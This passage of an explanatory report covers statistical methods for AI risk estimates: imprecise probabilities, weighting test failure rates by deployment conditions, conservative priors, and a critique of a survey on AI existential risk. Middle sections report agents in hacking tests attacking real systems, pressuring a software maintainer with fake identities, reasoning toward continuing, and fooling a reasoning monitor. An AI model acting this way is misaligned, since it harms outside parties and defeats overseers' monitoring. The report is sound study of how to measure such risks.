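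As of May 2026, Lohn had not yet seen belief and plausibility explored for AI risk. The most relevant criticism of his proposal is decades old and concerns the underlying theory. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can treat as certain something that each source considers nearly impossible. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a spy agency carried out an attack, another is 99% sure that a criminal gang did, and each gives the remaining 1% to an insider. The insider is the only suspect both consider possible, so after rescaling the rule assigns the insider 100%. Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, praised the theory's language for describing evidence but warned against always reading belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability. Lohn accepts that the combination rules can give strange results and that experts may be less accurate with these measures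 than with probabilities, which they have practised more, but his main aim is clearer communication.

### Walley's imprecise probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley developed a more general theory that represents uncertainty by a set of distributions, often called a credal set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains that the set can contain a single distribution, every possible distribution (complete ignorance) or something in between, such as all distributions that put the chance of heads between 0.28 and 0.7. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) counts Walley's theory among the standard foundations of the field.

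Each distribution in the set gives a quantity an expected value. The lowest is the lower expectation and the highest is the upper expectation. Walley interpreted them as buying and selling prices. For example, a contract might pay $1 million if a particular ransomware attempt succeeds. If all we know is that the chance of success is between 3.75% and 76.95%, we would buy the contract for up to $37,500, sell it for $769,500 or more, and do neither at prices in between. A Bayesian who put the chance at 31.5% would buy at any price below $315,000 and sell at any price above it.

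### Results too wide to act on

The usual complaint about all these methods is that their ranges are too wide, such as $37.5 million to $769.5 million, or 0.2% to 90%. Their defenders reasonably answer that the width reflects the evidence and that a narrower range would come from assumptions, but such wide ranges still don't help someone who has to make a decision.

A wide range can help direct research by showing which inputs need better data. *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) studies how inputs affect such ranges. One technique, pinching, replaces an uncertain input with a more precise one and measures how much the result narrows. In the example model, fixing execution at 50% narrows the range by 54%, to between $94 million and $428 million. Fixing privilege escalation at 70% narrows it by 33%, and fixing collection at 90% narrows it by only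 7%, so better data on execution would help most.

Wide ranges are also hard to prove wrong. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, note that comparing predictions with observations is more complicated when either is a range or a p-box. An analyst who always answers "$0 to $1 billion" will never be wrong about the example model, so a reviewer has to reward ranges for being narrow as well as for containing the outcome.

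### Evidence that widens a range

New evidence can make a range wider, an effect called dilation. Suppose exactly one of two firms has unpatched software, and we have no idea which. A criminal group tosses a fair coin to choose its target. If *p* is the unknown chance that firm A is vulnerable, the group picks the vulnerable firm with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ whatever *p* is. Then we learn that the group picked firm A. The probability that it picked the vulnerable firm is now *p*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that it picked firm B would have had the same effect.

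*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) describes the same jump with coin tosses and proposes adding confidences about the probabilities themselves. The ranges can still widen at lower levels, but the probabilities that follow from the highest level effectively do not. A Bayesian could say that these confidences are just the weights again. The other possible reply is that dilation is correct, since the 50% came from the coin, and once the coin has landed only our ignorance about the firms remains. This is a reasonable defence of the range as a description, but it is less satisfactory for decisions. Someone who judges a bet by its worst case would value it at half the prize before the toss and at nothing afterwards, and so might pay to avoid free information.

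The opposite problem is belief inertia, where evidence fails to narrow a range at all. If the set contains every beta distribution for the execution rate, one of them is equivalent to having already seen a million failures, and another to having seen a million successes. After 14 successes in 20 real attempts, the first still gives a rate near zero and the second a rate near 100%, so the range hasn't narrowed.

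Walley's remedy fixes the prior's weight, meaning how many imaginary observations each prior counts for, and lets only the prior means vary. With a weight of two, the estimate after 14 successes in 20 attempts lies between 14/22 and 16/22, or 64% to 73%. The flat prior gives 68%. The remedy works, but the analyst has to choose the weight. The range also covers only the disagreement between priors and leaves out sampling error, which has a standard error of about 10 percentage points for 20 attempts.

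### Choosing a decision rule

A Bayesian picks the option with the best expected result. With a set of distributions, different options can be best under different distributions, so the decision-maker needs another rule. For example, if expected yearly harm could be anywhere from $37.5 million to $769.5 million, the safeguard that halves it would reduce it by between $18.75 million and $384.75 million, so whether the safeguard is worth its cost can depend on which distribution is used.

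Joyce's rule requires us to prefer one option to another when it does better under every distribution in the set. Under this rule, we should buy the safeguard if it costs less than $18.75 million a year and reject it if it costs more than $384.75 million a year. Between those prices, the rule requires neither choice. A looser rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution, so in that range it permits either buying or declining.

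A worst-case rule always gives an answer. It compares the highest expected cost of each option, which is $769.5 million without the safeguard and $384.75 million plus the safeguard's price with it. Under this rule, the safeguard is worth buying at any price below $384.75 million. The rule in effect treats the most pessimistic figure as certain, and a Bayesian can fairly object that this is also a choice of weights, and an extreme one.

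The worst-case rule explains a common preference that no single prior can. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) discusses bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the composition of the second is unknown. Many people would pay less to bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour must give each a probability of 50%, the same as for the first urn. Someone who thinks the red share is between 30% and 70% and applies the worst-case rule would pay at most 30 for a chance to win 100 on either colour. Whether this caution is rational remains disputed.

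Defenders of imprecise probability see a separate rule as an advantage because it keeps evidence and caution apart. An analyst who must give one distribution may be tempted to make the inputs more pessimistic to protect the public, and readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the evidence. With a range, the analyst reports what the evidence allows, and a regulator chooses openly how cautious to be. This seems the best of the replies, provided the regulator actually makes that choice.

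### Why SaferAI chose Bayesian networks

Murray and colleagues considered imprecise probabilities, including Dempster-Shafer theory. They say these methods represent ranges of belief cleanly and separate ignorance from chance, but warn that calculating with them and comparing models can take a lot of computing. They chose Bayesian networks, which can handle steps that depend on each other, combine data with expert judgement and give the outputs they wanted, such as the probability of at least one successful incident in a year. In the companion review, Touzet and colleagues call Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk because analysts can keep updating them. Their table of estimation methods includes no methods that use imprecise probabilities.

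The objection that ranges take too much computation is reasonable for a large network with shared causes, but weak for a chain of required steps, where calculating the interval takes two multiplications per step. SaferAI's wish for claims like "X% probability of more than $Y" probably matters more, since a set of distributions generally gives a range for X.

One intermediate option is to report a family of risk curves, whose spread shows how far the sources or experts disagree. This is the top level of Paté-Cornell's scale, as Touzet and colleagues reproduce it. SaferAI's simulation keeps its experts separate, so in the earlier example with two experts it could report $108 million and $648 million alongside the mean. Another option is to assign likelihoods to broad bands. The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, which Touzet and colleagues also describe, does this on the grounds that precise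 figures suit novel or rare events poorly.

### When a range serves a decision better

A range is better than a single distribution when every value in it leads to the same decision. If the safeguard costs $15 million a year, it is worth buying even at the lowest estimate of harm, so arguing about the shape of the execution curve would waste time. The same applies when the whole range falls above or below a risk limit.

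Ranges also work well when any choice of distribution would be arbitrary, as with the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, or when experts disagree so much that averaging their estimates would produce a figure none of them believes. Reliability engineers do something similar when they look for the worst-case prior consistent with what they know. Lohn himself thinks ordinary probability is often appropriate for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to provide statistics.

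A distribution is more useful than a range when new records will soon be available to update it, or when a decision-maker has to rank many risks whose ranges overlap. It is also hard to avoid when the best decision differs across the range, as it does for the safeguard at $100 million a year. In that case, the analyst can report the full range and ask the experts only for the probability that expected harm exceeds the $200 million threshold. This still assigns a weight to part of the range, but the weight is a single number, and readers can see how the decision depends on it.

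## Setting priors over unknown deployment conditions

Some inputs have no data because the events they describe haven't happened yet. Before a company releases an AI system, testers can measure how often it fails in the laboratory, but not how often it will fail in use. The two rates can differ widely even if the system doesn't change.

Take an invented AI agent, meaning a system that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. It does something harmful in 1 of 1,000 sessions when its task is possible and in 1 of 10 when the task is impossible. Testers who set equal numbers of both kinds would measure a failure rate of about 5%. If only 1% of real tasks are impossible, the rate in use is about 0.2%, or 25 times lower. The general rule is:

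failure rate in use = sum over all conditions of (share of use under that condition × failure rate under that condition)

The shares act as weights and add up to 1. Tests can supply the failure rates, but the weights have to come from another source. Leaving a condition out of the tests gives it a weight of zero, which can make the measured rate far too low.

The shares must also be fractions of the right total, which in the example model is all ransomware attempts. It therefore doesn't matter that criminals make up a tiny fraction of an AI system's users. Suppose execution succeeds in 50% of attempts without AI, 52% with an AI system whose safeguards work and 65% with one whose safeguards are off. If these conditions account for 60%, 30% and 10% of attempts, the average success rate is 52.1% and the yearly harm is $328 million. If they account for 20%, 30% and 50%, the yearly harm is $366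 million.

### Evidence for the weights

| Unknown | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their purposes | Usage logs of the previous version | New abilities attract new users |
| Volume of use | Logs, growth of comparable products | Growth can change abruptly |
| Attackers | Threat intelligence, such as reports on criminal groups | It covers only attackers whom somebody has noticed |
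| Tools and permissions | Product settings, a staged release | Customers connect tools that the developer can't see |
| Safeguards | Tests of filters, records of users getting round them | Some users get versions without the filters |
| Defenders' response | Incident records, security exercises | Defenders and attackers both adapt after release |

A staged release, in which the developer first gives the system to a small group, is the only item on this list that provides data from real use of the new system. But the first users are rarely typical. If they are companies that the developer has vetted, their logs contain almost no information about how criminals would use the system.

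The list of conditions will also be incomplete. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant or an aircraft fails, whereas general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended environments. They also want analysts to assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, not just the AI model. An analyst can reserve some weight for unlisted conditions. If that weight is 1% and the failure rate under those conditions could be anything from 0 to 10%, they add between 0 and 1,000 failures per million sessions.

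The usual prior for several shares at once is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories and keeps the shares adding up to 1. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) describe it by an expected share for each category and a number of imaginary observations in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*. Suppose an analyst expects 0.1% of sessions to combine open internet access with disabled safeguards, and gives this guess the weight of 1,000 sessions, which amounts to one imaginary session with that combination. If 30 of the first 10,000 logged sessions have it, the estimate becomes 31/11,000, or 0.28%. A Monte Carlo simulation can draw a full set of shares from this distribution on each pass, then draw a failure rate for each condition.

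### What 10 runs in 122 can show

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, disclosed the results of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven AI models (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. This rate is easy to misread without weights for different deployment conditions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

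AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block help with hacking) to measure the most that the models could do. The public can't use the models in this configuration. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. The 8.2% is a failure rate under one unusual set of conditions, and it needs to be weighted before it can contribute to an estimate for ordinary use.

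Only the 8.2% in the following table comes from AISI. The other numbers are invented.

| Condition | Share of sessions | Failure rate | Failures per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 90% | 1 in a million | 0.9 |
| Agent with tools, safeguards on | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Agent with open internet access, safeguards off | 0.1% | 8.2% | 82 |

The total is about 93 failures per million sessions, and 88% of them come from the one session in a thousand under the risky condition. If that condition covered 1% of sessions, it alone would cause 820 failures per million. If it covered one session in 100,000, it would cause fewer than one per million, and most failures would come from agents with working safeguards. The 122 runs can't be used to estimate the first two rows, because none took place under those conditions. AISI therefore writes that it cannot yet say how likely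 such behaviour is outside testing.

An analyst can also start from a limit on failures and calculate how common the risky condition can be. If the limit is 100 failures per million sessions, the risky condition has to stay below about 0.11% of sessions. A developer that controls who gets safeguard-free access can enforce that cap, so part of the uncertainty about the weights comes from a decision the developer hasn't made yet.

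Even within the test, 8.2% is an average weighted by the number of runs each model had. AISI attributes 9 of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and the other to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The remaining five models had no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. The rates are 21%, 3% and zero, so the overall figure depends heavily on how AISI divided the runs among the models.

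The usual 95% interval for 10 failures in 122 runs, roughly 5% to 14%, is also too narrow here because it assumes the runs were independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so a failure in one run made failures in others more likely.

### A condition that everyone treated as certain

AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which neither Anthropic nor the partner that had built them knew that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

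An analyst who had modelled the danger of these tests to outsiders would probably have put the chance of isolation at 100%. The estimated harm would then have been zero, whatever the models might do with a connection. New evidence couldn't have corrected this input through Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a zero chance of a connection stays zero. Even a 0.1% chance that the tests weren't isolated would have let new evidence change the estimate and given someone a reason to check.

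Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but like AISI's 8.2%, this rate can't be separated into a weight and a failure rate without the number of runs that had an open connection. If one run in 1,000 was connected, about 4.3% of connected runs ended in a break-in; if one in 100 was connected, about 0.43% did. Both fit the six runs, but their predictions for agents that have internet access by design differ by a factor of ten.

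The choice of denominator can change the rate even more. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, the written records of what a model did. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further cases of similar severity. That makes seven runs in 481 million, or one in 69 million. This rate is 3,000 times lower than the earlier one because the second search covered far more runs in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible, not because the models had become safer.

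In the same assessment, Anthropic applied the cyber classifiers from its released products to the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers would have blocked all three, but three cases are too few to rule out a much lower detection rate. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true.

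### When a system treats its surroundings as a test

A system may also behave differently because something in its surroundings indicates that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that it will behave well in tests and badly in use, making the measured failure rate too low. The 2026 incidents suggest that a system may also do more harm when it reasons as if nothing around it is real.

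In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of that explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers replayed the incident from various points and edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

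Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to get rates for newer models. In a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way.

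A failure rate measured in simulation is hard to translate to real use. The rate in real use depends on how often the agent mistakes a real setting for a fake one, and testers can't measure that in simulations alone. Suppose an agent treats 40% of simulated settings as fake, acts harmfully in 80% of those cases and never does so otherwise. Its failure rate in simulation is 32%. Under otherwise similar conditions in real use, its failure rate would be 0.8% if it mistook 1% of real settings for fake ones, and 16% if it mistook 20% of them.

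Anthropic also cautions that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the automated tester in these simulations tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic adds that it doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke this behaviour, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in deployment.

The results also varied widely between kinds of test. In a second set of simulations, agents couldn't finish their tasks without probing or breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5.1, which had acted harmfully in a third of the hacking runs, never tried to break out. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, went from 27% in the hacking exercise to 70% in this one. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, so a rate from one condition is poor evidence about another.

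### A thousand clean tests

For a serious failure, the usual test result is no failures at all. Suppose a system passes 1,000 tests without one, and people then use it a million times. Assume for the moment that the tests perfectly represent use and that each use is independent. The chance of at least one failure still depends almost entirely on the prior:

| Prior on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of at least one |
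|---|---|---|
| Flat from 0 to 100% | 998 | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys (the U-shaped prior described earlier) | 500 | 97% |
| Half on "cannot fail", half flat | 1 | 0.1% |

After *n* tests without a failure, a flat prior gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* uses all go well. For *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 1,000,000, that is 1,001/1,001,001, or 0.1%. The Jeffreys prior gives approximately √(*n*/(*n* + *m*)), or 3.2%.

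The third prior gives even odds to a system that can't fail and one whose failure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first kind is certain to pass 1,000 tests, while the second has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of passing them all. After a system passes all 1,000, the odds are therefore 1,001 to 1 that it can't fail. Failures can occur in the million uses only in the remaining 0.1% of cases, where they average about 1,000.

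This last result seems much too reassuring. A flat distribution puts 99% of its weight on failure rates above 1%, and 1,000 clean tests practically rule those out. "Cannot fail" ends up with most of the probability mainly because the alternative was so implausible to begin with. If the other half of the prior were on a failure rate of one in 10,000, a system with that rate would pass all the tests 90% of the time. The tests would then hardly distinguish the two possibilities, and the chance of at least one failure in a million uses would be about 48% instead of 0.1%.

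Putting any weight on "cannot fail" is also hard to justify for most AI systems. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so few outputs have a probability of exactly zero. The assumption is more natural for a physical or technical barrier, such as a computer without a network connection, but the incidents Anthropic disclosed happened because people had been wrong about that kind of barrier.

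### The worst prior that fits what an assessor will assert

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend instead of choosing a whole prior. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the worst answer. Like the methods in the previous section, it uses a set of distributions, but it reports only the pessimistic end of the range.

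The method comes from work on safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear plants, where failures are too rare for tests to estimate their rate. Zhao and colleagues, in the robot paper, explain why the standard families of priors suit such systems poorly. Analysts choose these priors for mathematical convenience and count on later data to outweigh them. But after a catastrophic failure, engineers usually redesign the system, and the old data no longer apply. The current version therefore nearly always has no catastrophic failures on record, and a convenient prior can make that version look safer than the evidence warrants. AI developers who retrain a model after an incident create the same kind of record.

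Suppose an assessor specifies only a 50% chance that the system can't fail. The worst prior for the million uses puts the other 50% on a failure rate of about one in 130,000. A system with that rate would nearly always pass 1,000 tests and nearly always fail at least once in a million uses. After the system passes the tests, the chance of at least one failure in the million uses is therefore just under 50%, almost the same as before testing. With the flat shape in the table above, the same belief gave a 0.1% chance.

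In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to cases with a few failures and applied it to self-driving cars. They calculated how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. A flat prior and a standard statistical test both require 275 million miles. The conservative method requires 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than humans, but only 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident of this. A conservative method can therefore require less evidence than a flat prior, provided the strong initial belief is justified.

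A failure raises the required mileage much more under this approach than under a flat prior. For a claim about 2.6 times stricter, with one death on record, the assessor who started at 90% needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that the worst prior depends on the question. Suppose the assessor in the software example asks how confident to be that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. The worst prior for this question puts the doubtful half of the probability just above one in 1,000. A system with that rate passes all 1,000 tests about 37% of the time, so the assessor ends up 73% confident that the rate is acceptable.

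If the assessor reuses that prior for the million uses, they will calculate a 27% chance of at least one failure, when the true worst case is nearly 50%. The opposite mistake is worse, because the prior that was worst for the million uses has all its weight on rates far below one in 1,000 and would make the assessor certain that the rate is acceptable. A regulator who asks for "conservative assumptions" therefore has to say which result they should be conservative about.

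### Carrying a test result into a new setting

All these calculations assume that the tests represent use. The study of self-driving cars also covers the case where they may not. A company has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, just enough for the assessor who started at 90%, and now wants to operate in city B. The number of further miles it needs there depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous than A:

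| Confidence that city B is no worse | Further miles needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the company needs more miles in city B than it needed in city A. The assessor began with a strong belief about the cars' safety in A, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse.

The same formula limits what laboratory tests can show about an AI system. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the system meets its safety goal in tests and 80% confident that it fails no more often in use. In the worst case, the probability that both hold is only 70%, and there is a 20% chance that the system is excellent in tests but unacceptable in use. Clean tests can rule out a system that is bad in both settings, but they can't reduce the 20%, because a system that is excellent only in tests would pass them too. From tests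 alone, the assessor's confidence that the system is safe in use can't rise above 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. Past a certain point, more clean tests lower that confidence slightly, because a system that is excellent only in tests is the most likely to produce a spotless record.

This description fits a system that behaves well only when it detects a test. If evaluation awareness is a serious possibility, the developer would learn little from another thousand tests of the same kind, and should instead make tests harder to distinguish from real use, or monitor real use.

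Tests may also depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car making several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. Tests of AI systems often contain many variations on a few scenarios. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and all the wordings of a scenario pass or fail together, they count as only 50 tests. With a flat prior, the expected failure rate after no failures is then 1.9% instead of 0.1%.

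Salako and Zhao extend the conservative method to include doubt about whether tests are independent, with some surprising results. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, more clean tests will eventually reduce it. Sometimes a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a clean one. This is because strongly dependent tests can produce a long clean run even from an unreliable system, while an isolated failure followed by successes is evidence that the tests don't all pass or fail together.

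### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A count of zero failures doesn't show how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the model produces a given harmful response to each test query, even when that probability is far too small for the response to appear in a few attempts. It then extrapolates from the highest probabilities in the sample to the highest expected among many more queries. Engineers similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from fifty years of river levels.

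Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing the harmful response, and the most dangerous of 1,000 queries has a one in 10⁵ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, and the method assumes roughly that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. For a million queries, the exponent would be 5 × (5/6)³, or about 2.9, so the most dangerous query would have about a one in 800 chance. A developer could expect the behaviour to appear soon after release, although it might never have appeared in testing.

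Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemicals and attempts by a model to gain power. They could predict what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. This seems to improve on counting failures, and it accounts well for the volume of use, but it doesn't provide the other unknown weights. The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same mixture as the queries in use, so it will miss a danger that arises only with users, tools or tasks absent from the sample.

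More recent work tries to make the mixture itself realistic by replaying recorded situations to a new model. Anthropic replayed its incident transcripts to Opus 5, starting just before the original models had taken harmful actions. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time on the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never on the transcript of an internal research model. Anthropic cautions that each replay covered only a single step and began with another model's actions, so the results don't reliably predict what Opus 5 would do if it started the task itself. It says that building tests representative of deployment is an open research problem.

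### Checking the prior against early use

Once people start to use a system, their logs can show whether the assumed conditions were right. The robot paper has a useful method for this, which carries a range for the prior mean and a range for the prior's weight. Suppose tests suggest that between 1% and 5% of an agent's sessions will need a human to step in, and the analyst gives this a weight of 10 to 100 observations. The first 40 sessions in real use could turn out in two ways:

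| Sessions that need a human | New range for the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 40 | 1.4% to 4.3% |
| 8 of 40 | 6.4% to 17% |

In the first case the data agree with the prior and the range narrows. In the second they conflict with it, and the range becomes more than twice as wide. With an ordinary beta prior with a mean of 3% and a weight of 100, the mean would have moved to 7.9% and the estimate would have become only slightly less certain, without revealing the conflict.

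The wider range is more useful to someone managing a staged release because it indicates that the tests and the first users probably differ in some way nobody has identified. The developer should find out what that difference is before letting more people in. Averaging the two sets of data would hide it, and the next group of users may differ again.

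## Combining inputs that are wide or move together

Once every input has a distribution, a simulation can draw a value from each and multiply them. The product of wide distributions can be far more lopsided than any of its inputs. The result also depends on whether high values of one input tend to occur with high values of another.

### Why the mean of a product can far exceed its median

A lognormal's mean is e^(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Multiplying independent lognormal inputs adds their σ² values, so each extra input raises the ratio of the product's mean to its median.

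Suppose three inputs to the example model are lognormal, with 90% ranges of 10 to 1,000 groups, 1 to 100 attempts per group and $0.1 million to $10 million for the average loss. The success rates stay at their most likely values. Each of the three inputs has a σ² of 1.96 and a mean 2.7 times its median. Their product has a σ² of 5.88, so its mean is about 19 times its median (e^2.94). The median yearly harm is still $315 million, but the mean is about $6 billion, and 89% of draws fall below the mean.

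The highest 5% of draws supply 78% of that mean, which makes the mean hard to estimate by simulation. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 19% of the mean. Reducing the error to 2% would take roughly 900,000 draws.

Products of probabilities are lopsided too, even though no probability can exceed 100%. If a step usually has a 60% chance of success, a draw of 10% divides the result by six, while the highest possible draw multiplies it by only 1.67. If three steps have independent probabilities, each distributed uniformly between 0% and 100%, their product has a mean of 12.5% and a median of 6.9%.

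An estimator can therefore lower the expected harm just by giving a narrower range. This happened in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, where the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attackers with AI than the baseline had for attackers without it. Suppose the median is 10 attempts per group in both cases, but the 90% range is 1 to 100 without AI and 5 to 20 with it. With lognormal distributions, the mean falls from about 27 attempts to 11, so AI seems to prevent more than half of the attacks.

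### A survey that seemed to dissolve the risk

The best-known argument that applies this kind of skew to AI risk borrows its method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that reasonable estimates imply many alien civilisations, yet we see none. The researchers collected published estimates for each factor used to calculate the number of civilisations, picked one at random for each, multiplied them and repeated this many times. The average number of civilisations could be high even though many of the results implied that we are alone.

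Bates, a health economist, applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The essay estimates the chance that an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It adapts a six-step chain from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

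| Step, given the steps before it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets conditions that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
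| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked directly for the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, and built 5,000 artificial forecasts by randomly choosing one answer for each step, so a single forecast could combine the answers of six people. The risk was below 3% in about half of the forecasts and at least 50% in about 5%. The headline figure of 1.6% comes from converting each forecast's probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the probabilities was about 9.6%.

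These differences mattered in the contest because the Future Fund, whose central estimate was 15%, had given 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans.

The fall in estimated risk from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from two changes in the type of average used. Taking uncertainty into account by sampling the inputs independently can't lower the mean, because the mean of a product of independent inputs is exactly the product of their means. The 18.7% is the product of the averages in the table, which are geometric means of odds and can be pulled up strongly by answers very close to 100%. Using ordinary means for each step lowers the product to 9.7%, almost the same as the mean of the 5,000 forecasts. The rest of the fall comes from reporting the geometric mean of the forecasts instead of their ordinary mean.

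Bates ran several checks:

- Using only the experts' answers, or adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report, reduced the share of forecasts below 3% from about half to between 35% and 40%.
- Varying Carlsmith's original estimates by at most 1% gave almost the same result as the estimates themselves. This shows that the method doesn't create a wide spread when the inputs are nearly certain.
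- Merging the six steps into four made very low risks somewhat rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean.

In a later check suggested by a reader, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He called this an important limitation he had overlooked. A few very low answers therefore account for much of the result, and we can't tell from the survey whether those answers reflect special insight or a misunderstood question.

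### Does the mean or the median matter?

Several readers objected that 1.6% isn't the probability of a catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the overall chance is 18%, because it is the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each one is. The essay's results rule out 1.6% as the overall chance, because if 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

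The comparison with the Fermi paradox fails for the same reason. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so the mean is a poor guide to whether we should expect to see any. In the AI calculation, each forecast is already a probability of the event, so the mean of the forecasts is the overall chance.

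Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that his main point was about the whole distribution. He argued that people should prepare differently for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, so finding out which they live in is valuable. He compared this to buying a house in an area where one bad electrician wired some of the houses. The risk of fire might be 50% a year if the electrician wired the house and 1% if not, so the buyer should find out who wired it before doing anything else.

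This is a good argument for research, but it doesn't support the lower number. Suppose the electrician wired one house in five. An insurer that can't inspect the wiring faces a fire risk of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or 10.8% a year per house. The geometric mean of odds gives about 2.5%, and premiums based on that figure would be too low to cover the claims. For the same reason, a government that wants to limit expected harm needs the mean. The median is only useful for judging whether harm is more likely than not to be below a certain amount.

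The case for the geometric mean is stronger when combining several people's forecasts of one event. One reader noted that it had done well against other averages in tests on real forecasts. But Bates applied it to random mixtures of answers and described the results as worlds we might live in. If they are possible worlds, the ordinary mean is correct.

### Disagreement between people is not one person's uncertainty

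Another objection is that the survey doesn't measure the uncertainty that the essay describes. Suppose one respondent thinks our survival depends on a fair coin toss. Another thinks alignment is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance, and considers the two equally likely. Both would answer 50%. If all 42 people held the second view, their answers would have no spread, and the method would miss the distinction between safe and dangerous worlds that Bates wants to study.

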